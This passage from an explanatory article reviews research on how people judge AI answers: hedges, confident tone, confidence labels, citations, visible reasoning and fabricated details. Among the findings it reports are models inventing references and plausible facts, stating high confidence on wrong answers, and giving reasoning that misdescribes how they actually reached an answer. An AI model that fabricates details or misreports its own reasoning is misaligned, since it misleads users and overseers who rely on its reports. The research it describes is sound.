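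The models in this study are old, and the researchers chose questions that the models often got wrong, with accuracy ranging from 50% to 63%. A current assistant may do much better on everyday questions, so a reader who believes every answer would be right more often. If the assistant answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly, that reader judges 95 answers correctly but still misses all five errors.

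### Hedges, tone and confidence labels

People do respond to hedges. In the same experiment, they rated answers that began "I am sure" as most likely to be correct, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure".

The model produced these hedges, though, because the researchers told it how sure to sound, regardless of its probabilities. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. But because it had been told to sound unsure, it made up a reason for doubt, adding that they "may not necessarily have the same direction", which makes no sense if they are stuck together.

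A hedge can still be useful if a developer ties it to a real signal, such as the model's internal confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the hedge happened to match that confidence, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. People also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but they didn't get more of those right.

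Readers can infer less from the absence of a hedge than from its presence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concluded that models systematically failed to express their uncertainty, which led people to rely too much on wrong answers. The wording of a hedge also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

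A confident tone can discourage people from looking for mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a scene, presented in words and a picture, was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in most of the explanations and varied the tone. Phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about two fifths, which would lower a 50% chance to about 38%. That estimate includes explanations with no planted error, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Tone hardly changed people's trust in the model.

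Some designs put a confidence label beside the answer. In Warren's experiment, the label was high or low regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated answers with a high-confidence label 3.77 on average and those with a low-confidence label 3.62. The label changed the average rating by almost exactly as much as the answer's correctness did.

It is also unclear what people think a confidence label means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was right or came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and so saw no need to check the answer. This misreading is risky because a model can produce a high number without checking anything.

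Marking the doubtful parts of an answer has had mixed results. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words. Shading made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links in the answer. No version reliably helped people get more questions right.

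Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that coloured highlighting lowered people's trust. Orange marked low-confidence text and green marked high-confidence text. Orange and green together lowered trust less than orange alone did. Nobody saw green alone, so the experiment can't show whether it would have raised trust. The two studies also measured different things, agreement and trust, and people may agree with an answer they don't much trust if they have nothing better.

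### Links and precise details

Li and Aral showed 4,927 Americans search answers on subjects such as gun control and inflation, some with references and some without. Their main finding was that references made people trust the answers more and feel more willing to share them. The increase was the same when the references were invented or the links were broken.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and showed them answers with no citations, one or five. Some participants saw relevant citations, and others saw citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five.

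Unlike Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues found that people trusted random links less than relevant ones. This is probably because holding the mouse over a random link often showed an address that was visibly off topic, whereas an invented reference on the right subject can look fine until someone tries to open it. Even so, people held the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, just under 10%. When they did this with random links, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations.

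There is less research on precise details, such as the volume and page number ChatGPT gave for *Varghese*. The closest evidence comes from the moral scenes, where Park and colleagues tested three kinds of planted error.

| Planted error | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

About a third of readers missed an invented detail even with the picture and the story in front of them. A lawyer who reads "925 F.3d 1339" has nothing on the page to compare it with, so the miss rate is probably higher. Readers found missing steps harder to notice than inventions, as did the largest model in Madiraju's test of judges. One advantage of a precise detail over a vague statement is that someone can look it up.

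### Visible reasoning

Many assistants show their reasoning, or a summary of it, before the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether this helps people catch errors. They gave problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam to five groups of 25 people who had finished secondary school, so that most could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

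| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's table, full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This is more favourable to reasoning than the paper's summary, according to which reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Each figure is based on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. The same caution applies to the most hopeful result, that people who saw arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers less often.

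People accepted more answers but judged them less accurately when they found the reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't find the reasoning helpful. Reasoning that seems clear may simply be persuasive. It may also misdescribe how the model got its answer, as when Claude described carrying the 1 but had added the numbers another way.

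Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with AI help had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong.

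### Dr. Yamamoto's study

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) set out to prove that a reader who sees only a model's text, however skilled, cannot reliably tell knowledge from plausible invention.

One example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't. The question is identical in both cases, so a model that relies only on the question gives each reply the same probability whether or not the study exists.

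Mason and Anand count a model as honest if it gives the right reply with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small margin for error. If ε is 0.1, an honest model must report the conclusion at least 90% of the time in the world with the study and decline at least 90% of the time in the other world. These probabilities add up to at least 180%, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises for any ε below 0.5.

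A model could use a search to check whether the study exists, so Mason and Anand add a theorem about training. They imagine a rater who lacks the resources to check. The rater sees the same plausible answer whether or not the study exists and gives it the same reward, so training changes the model in the same way in both cases. Adding more raters doesn't help if each one sees only the same text or a previous rater's verdict.

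### Where the proof applies

The arithmetic is right, but the theorem about Dr. Yamamoto applies to fewer cases than it seems to. It compares the same fixed model in two worlds, but if the study existed, the training text might mention it, and a model trained on that text would give different probabilities. The theorem therefore matters most for facts that left little or no trace in the training text, such as Adam Kalai's birthday. It also covers only what a model can do, not what a reader can find out.

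The theorem about training depends on a rater who can't tell the two cases apart. Mason and Anand checked their proofs in Lean, but they acknowledge that the code assumes such a rater and doesn't show that real raters are like this. They argue only in prose that, because the rewards are identical, a model can never learn to be honest. This argument overlooks that a model can learn from questions a rater can check and apply the lesson to other questions, as the models trained with VeriFY did.

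Real readers are also better able to judge an answer than the rater in the proof. Anyone can search for Dr. Yamamoto, and a specialist in mitochondria may already know that there is no such study. In the exam experiment, people who saw only DeepSeek's answer judged 80% of the answers correctly if they said they already knew the solution, and about 47% if they didn't.

A reader with no outside knowledge can still have some evidence about whether an answer is correct. Mason and Anand asked four small open models 200 questions each. Half had known answers, and the rest were meant to provoke fabrication, for example by asking about people who don't exist. Fabricated answers tended to be longer than correct ones, though length alone was a weak signal, with an AUC of 0.63. Participants in Steyvers's experiment assumed the opposite and put more faith in longer explanations.

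Answer length was a useful guide to which answers to check. Without any checks, 75.8% of the answers were acceptable. Checking 30% of them, chosen by length, and replacing the fabrications found with an abstention raised the figure to 87.6%. Checking 30% at random would have raised it to only about 83%. Choosing by the models' token probabilities raised it to 90.2%, but most users can't see those probabilities.

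### Asking a model how sure it is

Mason and Anand also asked models from the same four families, "How confident are you in this answer?" The AUC was between 0.28 and 0.36, which is worse than guessing. In an invented example, a model gives two correct answers with stated confidence of 70% and 85%, and three wrong answers with 75%, 80% and 95%. The correct answer has the higher confidence in only two of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer (85% against 75% and 80%), so the AUC is 2/6, or 0.33.

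An AUC of 0.28 means that, ties aside, the wrong answer had the higher confidence in 72% of pairs. A reader who knew this could choose the less confident answer each time and be right equally often. That is better than any other text feature Mason and Anand tried, none of which had an AUC above 0.70. Their result is therefore evidence that the text did carry a signal, although the stated confidence would mislead a reader who took it at face value.

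The pattern probably doesn't hold everywhere. Confidence was highest on questions designed to elicit plausible fabrications, such as one about a syndrome with a made-up name, and ordinary users ask fewer of those. Mason and Anand give only the range of scores, not figures for each model. The paper is also inconsistent about whether fabrications come with more or less uncertainty in the token probabilities, which makes its explanation of the result hard to assess.

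Other researchers have found stated confidence more useful. Steyvers and colleagues cite work by Tian and colleagues (2023), who got well-calibrated confidence on short questions by choosing their prompts carefully. Palod and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that this can work but depends heavily on how researchers ask. They also cite one in which models were often overconfident, particularly on specialised subjects.

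Steyvers and colleagues also tried the kind of self-check that Phalod studied, and it scored 0.78 on trivia with a small version of GPT-4o. Phalod's scores ranged from well below chance to well above it, depending on the model and the test. Because the range is so wide, users can infer very little from an unfamiliar assistant's "I'm 90% sure" unless someone has tested that assistant on similar questions.

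### What each cue is worth

| Cue | What it can show | What it doesn't show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | No fault garbled the text | That the answer is true | People rated wrong answers 3.63 and correct ones 3.78 out of 5 (Warren and colleagues) |
| Length | How much there is to check | That the model knows more | Longer explanations raised confidence but didn't help people spot errors (Steyvers and colleagues) |
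| Precise detail | Something to look up | That the thing exists | A third of readers missed an invented detail with the scene in view (Park and colleagues) |
| Hedging | Real doubt, if the developer tied the wording to a signal | That an answer without a hedge is safe | Matching hedges to internal confidence helped people tell right from wrong (Steyvers and colleagues) |
| Stated confidence | Likely accuracy, for some models and questions | That anyone checked the answer | AUC of 0.28 to 0.36 in four families of open models (Mason and Anand) |
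| Citations | Where to start checking | That the page exists or supports the answer | Invented references raised trust as much as real ones (Li and Aral) |
| Visible reasoning | Steps that an informed reader can test | How the model really got its answer | People accepted more correct answers and as many wrong ones (Palod and colleagues) |
| Gibberish | Something went wrong with this answer | Whether the next answer is true | ChatGPT recovered overnight in 2024, too soon for retraining |

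### Gibberish and the next answer

Gibberish is the easiest of these cues to read correctly, because anyone can spot it, whereas a fabrication looks just like a true sentence.

This difference can make people check too little. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, of whom only 14 said they always verified answers and 39 said they never did. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only when something seems obviously false. Discarding only the obvious failures leaves nearly all the false answers in place. Suppose 1,000 answers include 2 of gibberish and 100 fluent fabrications. Discarding the gibberish leaves 100 false answers among 998, which is still about 10%.

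People may also lose too much trust after they see gibberish, which is easy to recognize as a failure. No experiment seems to have tested this directly, but Warren and colleagues measured how trust changed when people learned whether the answer they had read was right. Among those who had seen a sign of the model's confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points, about three times as much, if it was wrong.

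It makes sense to trust a model somewhat less after a factual error, because it may well get similar questions wrong. After gibberish, whether to trust it less depends on the cause. A fault that is still active can spoil the next answer too, as some Claude users found in 2025, and garbled text left in a conversation can affect later answers, so it is sensible to start a new conversation. But once engineers have fixed a serving fault, the model has the same learned numbers as before, so it is still as likely to name Canberra as Australia's capital or to invent a birthday for Adam Kalai as it was before the fault.
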